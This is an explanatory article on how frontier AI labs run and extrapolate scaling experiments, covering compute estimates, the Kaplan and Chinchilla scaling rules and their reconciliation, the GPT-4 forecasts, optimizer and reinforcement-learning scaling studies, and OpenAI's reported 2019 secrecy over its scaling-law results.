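# Scaling experiments at frontier AI labs and the secrecy around them

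## What does it mean to improve AI by adding compute?

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. One way these labs improve their models is to rerun a training method that already works with more data and computing power. To predict the results of a larger run, they carry out scaling experiments, in which they do training runs of increasing size and measure how the results change. The findings guide billions of dollars of spending, and labs often keep them private.

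### Predicting the next token

Most of these experiments concern language models, which predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by Gwern Branwen on why larger models work better, includes the sentence "Jefferson was President after Washington". If each of these five words is one token, a model given "Jefferson was President after" assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Real text has more tokens than words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and trained its models on web pages containing 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens.

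The model turns the input into those probabilities using a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The number of parameters is the model's size. They start out more or less random, so the first predictions do too. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a program compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made those tokens more probable. Kaplan and colleagues' standard setup made 250,000 such adjustments, each based on about half a million tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the token that comes next.

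Branwen describes roughly the order in which a model learns things during training. It starts with the frequencies of letters and spaces, then learns which words exist, and then which words tend to appear together, so that "Jefferson" makes "Washington" more likely nearby. Only later does it learn how word order affects meaning, so that it can tell the true sentence "Jefferson was President after Washington" from the false "Washington was President after Jefferson."

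The loss measures how poorly the model predicts text. For each prediction, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "Washington" and the model gave it a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.30; at 50% it is 0.69, and at 100% it is zero. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text held out from training (660 million tokens, in Kaplan and colleagues' case), and lower is better. The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. An average loss of 2.30 corresponds to about the same uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

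The loss cannot reach zero on real text. "Jefferson was President after Adams" is just as true, and no amount of training will let a model predict with certainty which of the two names a particular writer chose.

A pretrained model continues text, so if asked who was President before Jefferson, it may well produce more quiz questions instead of an answer. Post-training covers the later stages that turn it into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. One of these is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that succeed. In a November 2026 post, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI describes pretraining as creating a model's abilities and the later techniques as drawing them out. Loss does not measure all of the resulting improvement. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, greatly increases what the model can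 do without lowering its loss.

"Adding compute" can therefore refer to either stage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that labs mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023, and began to scale up reinforcement learning as well in 2024. The public evidence is much better for pretraining. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out even how fast it grows.

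### Counting the arithmetic

Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For pretraining, a short rule gives a good estimate. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the prediction costs two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another four. That makes six operations per parameter for each token of training text:

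training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Chinchilla, for example, is a language model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*). At six FLOP per parameter per token, the training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed would need about two weeks to do that much computation.

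The rule is an approximation that leaves out the operations that grow with the length of the passage the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues considered these a small share of the total for models of the shapes they studied. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about an eighth below Hoffmann and colleagues' figure of 5.76 × 10^23, which is close enough for most purposes. The error is more serious for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any given token, so the full parameter count overstates the work.

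In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) offers the same rule to developers of large "dense" models (those that use all their parameters on every token) as one way to check whether they have crossed the law's compute thresholds. Two of its worked examples show that a smaller model can take more compute to train. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with only 600 million parameters took nearly twice as much, 1.3 × 10^23, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The guidelines also let developers leave out compute spent on exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. On that reading, a lab's scaling experiments do not count towards the total for the model they helped to plan.

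Chinchilla's training run was small by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run in Epoch's overview, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 850 times Chinchilla's total.

### A power law in numbers

What does all this extra arithmetic buy? Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls with compute along a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor too. In symbols, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, and it does so whether the run was small or large to begin with. For a model that starts with a loss of 3.00, the arithmetic goes like this:

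| Compute | Loss |
|---|---|
| starting run | 3.00 |
| 10 times as much | 2.67 |
| 100 times | 2.38 |
| 1,000 times | 2.12 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.50 |

Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3%, and halving the loss takes a million times the compute. These gains are small but regular. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so someone who has measured its slope on small runs can extend it to a large one. It is less clear how far the line can safely be extended. The relation also depends on parameters and data growing together, and the gains shrink if a lab increases only one. The line must eventually flatten because text is never fully predictable.

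An 11% fall in loss for ten times the price may matter more than it sounds, partly because the later gains in prediction are numerically tiny even where they are important. Branwen gives the example of a sentence about a woman eating ice cream that contains one pronoun. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random differs from one that always gets it right by less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit is another unit of loss), yet any reader would notice the mistake. Amodei uses invented figures to show how performance on tasks might rise with training cost: a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

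The power law describes only the loss. A lab cannot use it to predict which skills will appear at which point on the line, and Pachocki writes that this was not at all clear in advance for OpenAI's own models.

### Two routes to a better model

One way to improve a model is to move along the line by using the same method with more compute. The other is to find a better method, which lowers the whole line, so that the same compute gives a lower loss. Better methods include changes to the model's architecture, to the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and to the choice and cleaning of the training text. Most of these improvements are modest, but they add up. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in just two models, Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

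The compute multiplier expresses the gain from a better method as an equivalent increase in compute. If a new method reaches the same result as the old one with half the compute, its multiplier is 2. In Amodei's example, a multiplier of 2 lowers the cost of the 40% score on coding tasks from $10 million to $5 million. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and once in a while one of about 10. Under the power law above, a multiplier of 10 lowers the loss by 11%, the same as using ten times the compute. Researchers also speak of "effective compute", which is the actual compute times the multiplier. With a method twice as efficient, Chinchilla's effective compute would have been 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

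(Amodei reckons in dollars and so counts better chips among the things that shift the curve. Strictly, a cheaper chip lowers the price of each operation and leaves the number of operations alone.)

According to Amodei, when labs gain a tenfold multiplier, they put the whole saving into a more capable model instead of spending a tenth as much, because more capable models are so valuable.

The combined gain from several improvements can be smaller than the product of their separate multipliers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested a series of improvements singly and then together. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured combined gain was 7.9. An improvement's multiplier can also depend on the size of the run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical method that has a multiplier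 of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000 at 10^25. A lab that tried it only on small models would think it was a minor improvement. The search for better methods therefore also needs scaling experiments, to measure how much such methods help at different sizes.

### What a lab can keep to itself

These results are most useful just before a very large run. As Hoffmann and colleagues point out, a lab can usually afford to train its biggest model only once, so it discovers a bad plan after it has spent the money. Gopher, for example, had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and trained on about a fifth as many tokens. It used about the same amount of compute but did worse on nearly every test.

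A lab can guard or give away four different things, and discussions of AI secrecy often run them together.

The smallest of the four is the fact that a method keeps improving with scale. It can be stated in one sentence, but it may still be the most valuable, at least while competitors doubt it. Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the only real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it. Branwen saw OpenAI in 2020 as betting on a secret of this kind, and the company had reportedly withheld such a result for part of 2019.

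The fitted curve also gives the line's slope and position, which let a lab estimate how much compute the next model will need and how much better it will be. A rival cannot simply copy these numbers, because the constants in Kaplan and colleagues' formulas depend on how they split text into tokens. Pachocki's post gives the loss of successive OpenAI models but not the compute used for each, so readers can see the progress but cannot plot it against compute.

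The training recipe is everything someone would need to repeat the run: the data and its mixture, the architecture, the split of compute between parameters and tokens, and many settings, such as how much to adjust the parameters at each stage. Most compute multipliers are part of the recipe. Someone who obtains the recipe still has to pay for the training.

Anyone with a model's trained weights, the final values of its parameters, and suitable hardware can run the model without training it. But the weights reveal little about how a lab arrived at them. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-V3, for example, but Amodei notes that outsiders can verify only the model's size, not the number of tokens it was trained on. Without the token count, they can't use the rule of six to check the compute, or the training cost of about $6 million that DeepSeek reported. The AI Act's exemptions for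 open-source models leave the same gap. According to the European Commission, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use to qualify, but none of this requires releasing scaling results.

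## How do labs test how far a method will scale?

A lab that can train its largest model only once has to learn what it can from smaller runs. The lab usually fixes a method, trains a series of small models with it, tunes each model's settings fairly, fits a curve to the losses and extends the curve to the planned size. When the large run finishes, the lab compares the result with the forecast. Small decisions in this procedure can change the curve, and such decisions led the two best-known scaling studies to give conflicting advice about how to allocate a compute budget.

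### From small runs to a forecast

Keeping the method fixed means using the same kind of architecture, training text and way of splitting text into tokens at every size. A network can be made larger by adding depth or width, so Kaplan and colleagues tested whether its shape mattered. They trained models of the same size but different shapes, and the loss varied by only a few percent, even when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40. A lab can therefore pick a sensible shape and treat size as a single number.

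An error of a few percent in the predicted loss is large when doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3%. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a general way to convert changes in loss into changes in estimated compute. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, a 2% change in the loss can mean a 40% change in the estimated compute. Forecasts therefore need to be accurate to a fraction of a percent to be useful.

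The small models should cover a wide range of sizes, because a short stretch of curve looks straight whatever its true shape. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. *Skaling* (2026) reports a grid of 134 runs across 15 model sizes, from 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters. Together the runs used about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, or half a percent of the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

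Each model also needs suitable settings. Two of the most important are the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is the amount of text used to calculate each adjustment. The best values change with the size of the model. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) found that better settings lowered the loss substantially in small runs but only marginally in larger ones. If a lab doesn't tune these settings, its small models do worse than they should, the loss seems to fall faster with scale than it really does, and the forecast for the large model is too optimistic.

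Searching for the best settings at full size would take too much compute, so researchers extrapolate those too. Porian and colleagues searched over learning rates and batch sizes for models of 5 to 108 million parameters, checked the results at 220 million, and fitted power laws to choose the settings for their other models.

A lab can test a fitted curve before relying on it for an expensive run by leaving its largest existing runs out of the fit and then predicting their results. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) does this with 245 of the training runs behind Chinchilla. A power law fitted to the 221 runs of up to 4 billion parameters predicted the losses of the larger runs with an average error of 1.34%, compared with 0.79% for a formula that allows for some curvature. Qiu and colleagues convert these errors to roughly 27% and 16% of the compute.

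*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that scaling laws hold even for models with a few million parameters if the tuning is rigorous, but says that researchers must extrapolate from them carefully. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), for example, fits a formula to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and uses it to predict the loss of models with 60 to 600 million, many of them trained on repeated text. The paper describes the transfer as clean, but the typical error was about 8% of the loss. That may be accurate enough to show a broad trend, but not to choose between two methods that differ by a few percent.

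### Two rules for dividing a budget

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate power law for each thing that can hold a model back. With N for parameters, D for tokens and C for compute, their formulas are:

- loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, when the model is small and the text plentiful
- loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, when the text is limited and the model large
- loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, when compute is limited and the lab divides it in the best way (C is in petaflop-days of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP)

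For 1.5 billion parameters and ample text, the formula for N gives a loss of about 2.30. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95.

The formula for compute assumes that the lab knows how to divide it between a bigger model and more text. Researchers call the division with the lowest loss compute-optimal. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27. By this estimate, a lab should put most of any extra compute into a larger model and stop training it long before it has finished improving. OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models were trained this way.

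Hoffmann and colleagues returned to the question two years later, training over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute between model size and training text in three ways. In the first, they trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave an exponent of 0.50 for model size. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and tried many model sizes at each. At a given budget, a model that is too small has too little capacity to learn from the text, and one that is too large is trained on too little text, so the losses form a valley. The bottoms of the nine valleys gave an exponent of 0.49.

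They also fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. For a fixed budget C, the sum is smallest when model size is proportional to C raised to the power β/(α + β), an exponent estimated at 0.46. By all three estimates, parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

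For example, by the rule of six, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule calls for a model about 5.4 (10^0.73) times as large, while Chinchilla's calls for one about 3.2 (10^0.50) times as large. Under both rules, the rest of the increase in compute is used to train on more text.

| Compute | Rule | Parameters | Tokens |
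|---|---|---|---|
| starting run | | 1 billion | 20 billion |
| 10 times | Kaplan | 5.4 billion | 37 billion |
| 10 times | Chinchilla | 3.2 billion | 63 billion |
| 1,000 times | Kaplan | 155 billion | 129 billion |
| 1,000 times | Chinchilla | 32 billion | 632 billion |

The two plans are still fairly similar after one tenfold increase in compute. After three, Kaplan's model is almost five times the size of Chinchilla's and is trained on less than one token per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla's.

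Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule at the budget DeepMind had used for Gopher, nearly 200 times the largest of their nine fixed budgets. They estimated from their fits that the best size was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they trained Chinchilla at the top of that range. It answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. This is strong evidence that Gopher's 280 billion parameters were too many, but weaker evidence that 70 billion was the best size, since they had only these two comparable runs at that scale. They also saw signs that the best size grows more slowly at high compute than a power law implies, so even their rule may make very large models too big.

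### Why the rules disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to the learning-rate schedule. Labs usually raise the learning rate during a short warmup at the start of a run and then lower it gradually, and much of the improvement comes as it falls. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 131 billion tokens long, for nearly all their runs. When they measured a model's loss partway through, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than it would have been in a run planned to end there. This explanation is plausible, but Hoffmann and colleagues did not show that it accounted for the gap.

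Porian and colleagues tested it. They rebuilt something close to Kaplan's setup, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, and corrected one suspected fault at a time over more than 900 runs. At each stage they measured the exponent for the best model size. On one of their two datasets it moved as follows:

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.84 |
| counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
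| shorter warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| settings tuned for each size, with no decay | 0.50 |

(The series starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' direct measurement was 0.88. They reached 0.73 by correcting for the fixed batch size afterwards.)

Matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length barely changed the exponent, and the setup that finally agreed with Chinchilla used a constant learning rate. So although Hoffmann and colleagues had the better rule, their explanation for it seems to be wrong.

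A language model has an embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which turns such lists back into probabilities for tokens. Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of the model size because the trends looked cleaner without them, and they also left out the last layer's arithmetic. This way of counting leaves out about 10% of the compute in Porian and colleagues' larger models and about 90% in the smallest.

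The warmup also hurt small models the most, because it lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the ideal length of some entire small runs. Those models needed extra text to get through the warmup, so the measured best amount of text was too high for small models and then seemed to grow slowly as compute increased.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reaches a related conclusion mostly by simulation. It uses Chinchilla's formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, leaves out the embedding parameters as Kaplan did, and recovers an exponent close to 0.73. The two analyses differ on how much the counting problem matters, and Porian and colleagues need more causes to explain the full discrepancy. But in both, the distortion shrinks as models grow, which changes the slope of the fitted line.

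### A second look at Chinchilla

Chinchilla's own numbers also had a problem. Hoffmann and colleagues had published a plot of their runs but not the data behind it. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI recovered the runs from the image file, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. They then refitted the loss formula to 240 of the points.

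The original fit, to four digits, was:

loss = 1.693 + 406.4 / N^0.3392 + 410.7 / D^0.2849

The new one is:

loss = 1.817 + 482.0 / N^0.3478 + 2,085 / D^0.3658

At Gopher's compute, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter. But DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. The new constants also give about 20, with an exponent of 0.51 for model size.

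The cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The result was so small that the program stopped before it had found the best constants, as one of the lead researchers later confirmed. The same fault made their margin of error far too narrow. They reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated would take about 600,000 training runs. Rounding added to the problem, because printing another exponent, 0.2849, as 0.28 inflates the penalty for limited text by about 13% for a typical run.

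*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) has since repeated the exercise with a more precise way of reading the plot. It finds an exponent of about 0.50, which still supports the rule that parameters and text should grow together, but its margin of error is more than forty times wider than the published one.

The choice between the two rules matters more as compute grows. For the plans in the table above, the losses at ten times the starting compute are almost the same by the corrected formula, 2.30 for Kaplan's rule and 2.29 for Chinchilla's. At a thousand times, they are 2.06 and 2.03, and a lab using Chinchilla's rule could reach 2.06 with less than half the compute that Kaplan's rule needs.

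### The GPT-4 forecasts

In both studies, the researchers chose which models to train in order to learn about scaling. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using the same technique to develop a product. GPT-4 was too large to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI built training methods that behaved predictably at every scale, then used small runs to forecast the large one.

To predict GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data, and made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any of that run's early results. The final loss matched the forecast almost exactly. This was a much longer extrapolation than in the tests that hold out a few of the larger Chinchilla runs.

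OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that the average negative logarithm of the pass rate falls roughly as a power of compute, so it follows a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes. The small models used for this forecast were trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and again recorded its forecasts before training ended. It published the plot for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the other forecasts were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 scored below the forecast.

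These results are impressive, but outsiders have to take much of them on trust. OpenAI scaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 equals 1 and gave no figures for the model's size or training compute, so readers can see that the method worked but cannot refit the curve.

### Testing an improvement at several sizes

Labs can use the same approach to test whether a new method is better than an old one. They fit a curve to the old method's results, then train the new method at several sizes, because its advantage can depend on the size of the run. From the curve, they work out how much more compute or text the old method would need to match each of the new method's results.

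*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) shows how much care this takes. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and the standard one is AdamW. Many papers had claimed that a replacement trained models up to twice as fast. The study compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and trained them on one to eight times Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter.

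They tuned every optimizer separately. Starting from published settings, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. This took too much compute for the larger models, so they identified the settings that needed to change with scale, searched only over those, and fitted formulas to predict their best values at 1.2 billion parameters. For AdamW, they checked the prediction with a full search at that size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

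To measure a speedup, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of training text for each model size. If another optimizer reached a given loss after 10 billion tokens, and AdamW would have needed 13 billion according to the curve, the speedup was 1.3.

Much of the reported progress came from poor tuning of AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank as the models grew. The best optimizers, such as Muon, which adjusts each layer's parameters together as a matrix, were about 1.4 times as fast at the smallest size and about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion, although they trained no model that large.

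They also found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate falls towards the end of a run. A lab that stops a comparison early to save money may therefore choose the worse optimizer.

Later work suggests that gains from better optimizers can last as models grow, provided the settings are scaled correctly. Qiu and colleagues obtained a speedup of about 1.4 times over AdamW with Muon and two similar optimizers, and it held steady from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong scaling, the speedup vanished quickly. The team behind Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, had meanwhile trained it with a variant of Muon.

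*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) modifies the optimizers so that the overall size of each parameter matrix stays constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, this version of Muon was 20–30% faster than AdamW, while ordinary Muon was about 10% faster. At 8 billion parameters, its final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's. But the researchers picked the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, a practice the first paper warned about.

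So the first study's shrinking gains were real for the methods as Wen and colleagues ran them, but at least partly avoidable. This is awkward for labs because a test at several sizes measures a new method together with the rules for adjusting its settings, so a good method with bad rules looks like one that does not scale.

### Curves for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning had no accepted equivalent of these laws until quite recently, at least in public. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) was the first large systematic study, done partly at Meta. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. DeepSeek had used about 100,000 GPU-hours, on an older type of chip, to train R1-Zero with reinforcement learning.

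In most of the experiments, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They held back 1,000 problems, and every 100 training steps they had the model attempt each one 16 times and recorded the average pass rate.

A pass rate cannot rise above 1, so a plain power law is a poor fit. Khatri and colleagues used an S-shaped curve instead:

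R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point of 40% after 5,000 GPU-hours. With B equal to 1, it would score 56% after 50,000 GPU-hours and 58% after 100,000.

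The formula separates changes that help a model reach the same ceiling sooner from changes that raise the ceiling. A single comparison would mix them up. Khatri and colleagues found that the way they averaged the training signal or ordered the problems mostly affected the speed. The choice of loss function, which defines what the training rewards, could move the ceiling, and numerical precision could too. In one setup, doing the last layer's arithmetic with more digits raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

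Some methods that led early fell behind later. Training with small batches of problems looked better at first, but larger batches reached a higher ceiling. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but gave better results in the end. A lab that judged by a short run would have made the wrong choice both times, but the fitted curves could identify the better option from the early part of training.

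The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL. To check that each part was still useful, they removed one part at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours, fitting a curve to the first 8,000 and using it to predict the rest. Most versions reached a similar ceiling, and the parts mainly affected how quickly training approached it. The extra precision, which had helped a lot elsewhere, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other parts were in place. Finally, they ran the full recipe for 100,000 GPU-hours, and the curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely matched the rest.

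This is real progress, but the forecast is more modest than OpenAI's for GPT-4, since it covers a doubling of compute within one run, while OpenAI's covered a factor of 10,000 between different models. Near a ceiling, doubling compute may change little. In the invented example, it adds less than two percentage points. The ceilings from three repeated runs of ScaleRL varied by about 0.02 either way, so the method cannot distinguish recipes whose ceilings are closer than that. It also works only for recipes that remain stable, and some that the researchers tried broke down after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

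The curve applies to one model and one set of training problems. When Khatri and colleagues used a larger mixture-of-experts model, it surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and had a much higher ceiling. They could predict each model's progress from its own early results, but they left predicting the ceiling from a model's size or pretraining to future work.

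### Forecasts that outsiders can check

The best public tests for pretraining now come from projects that publish their runs. One is Marin, an open project to train language models, which also supported Wen and colleagues' work. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a family of models trained with one recipe at budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The team forecast this model's final loss from runs that used 300 times less compute and registered the forecast in advance. It was within 0.2% of the actual loss, which is equivalent to an error of about 4% in compute by Qiu and colleagues' conversion.

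Marin then tried a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active on any token. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team registered a forecast loss of 2.252 about a month before the post, and that the run finished below that figure. The model did better than predicted, but the forecast was still inaccurate.

At 10^23 FLOP, these runs are smaller than Chinchilla's and thousands of times smaller than the largest commercial ones, so they cannot show whether the curves hold at the frontier. They do add a public forecast, made before the results were known, and a recipe that other people can rerun. OpenAI had also registered forecasts for GPT-4 in advance, but privately, and it did not publish the recipe.

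### What the curve leaves out

A lab with a good curve knows roughly what loss its next model will have, but much less about what the model will be able to do. Even a real improvement in loss may not show up in a model's test scores. Wen and colleagues found that Muon still beat AdamW on loss at 1.2 billion parameters, but the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98 over ten benchmarks, against 67.15 for the one trained with AdamW.

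Part of the reason is that the loss is an average over many tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular skill. Two models can have the same average loss and be good at different things. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to forecast a model's benchmark scores from its earlier scores and the probabilities it assigns to individual tokens, and finds that these probabilities contain information useful for the forecast that is lost in the average.

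Still, benchmark scores can sometimes be predicted. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, which used models of up to 600 million parameters, the loss alone was enough to determine benchmark performance, whether the models trained on repeated or paraphrased text. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* fits accuracy directly to the training budget, without using the loss. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a formula with two constants closely matched the accuracy of models of up to 17 billion parameters. Marin also forecasts scores on MMLU, HumanEval and a set of school mathematics problems for its Delphi models.

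All of these methods need an existing test, and they work best when small models can already do some of it. OpenAI's formula for HumanEval uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined when the pass rate is zero, so OpenAI limited the forecast to problems that every model used to fit the formula had solved at least once. But a lab's small models may well completely lack the abilities it would most like to predict, such as those that would make a model dangerous.

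A trend can also reverse. OpenAI gives the example of Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Larger models had scored worse on it than smaller ones, and extrapolating from their scores suggested a further decline, but GPT-4 scored far higher than any of them.

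## What did OpenAI keep secret in 2019?

The best-known case of a lab withholding scaling experiments involves an OpenAI team called Foresight. The team trained existing algorithms on growing amounts of data and computing power to find out how far they would improve. *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, Karen Hao's February 2020 profile of the company in MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI hid the results for about six months because it saw them as a competitive advantage.

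According to Hao, OpenAI told its staff not to reveal the results, and people who left signed nondisclosure agreements. In January 2020 the team quietly posted a paper, almost certainly Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which appeared on 23 January. Counting back six months puts the start of the secrecy in about July 2019.

OpenAI also withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but did so publicly. It announced the model in February 2019 and at first released only a small version, saying that people might misuse the full one. It released the full model in November. Outsiders knew what OpenAI was withholding and argued about it for months. By contrast, hardly anyone outside the company knew that Foresight's results existed, so hardly anyone could have asked for them.

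### How well supported is the account?

Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and other experts. Many of the current and former employees insisted on anonymity because they had no permission to speak or feared retaliation. The passage on Foresight names no source, so readers cannot identify who supplied the claims about the six months, the instructions to staff, the nondisclosure agreements and the motive.

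Some of the surrounding facts are easier to check. Arden Koehler interviewed Danny Hernandez, a member of the Foresight team, for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity. The episode's web page credits Foresight with two published papers and encourages listeners to apply to join it, so the team's existence was public, even if some of its results were secret. Anthropic, which several of the researchers later founded, has dated the work on scaling laws to 2019.

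That confirms a gap of six months between the first results and the paper, but researchers often need that long to finish their experiments and write them up. The delay amounted to secrecy only because of the instructions and the agreements, and Hao's reporting is the only source for those. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats that OpenAI had kept some projects quiet, made employees sign nondisclosure agreements and forbidden them to talk to the press. But it draws on Hao's article, so it adds no independent support.

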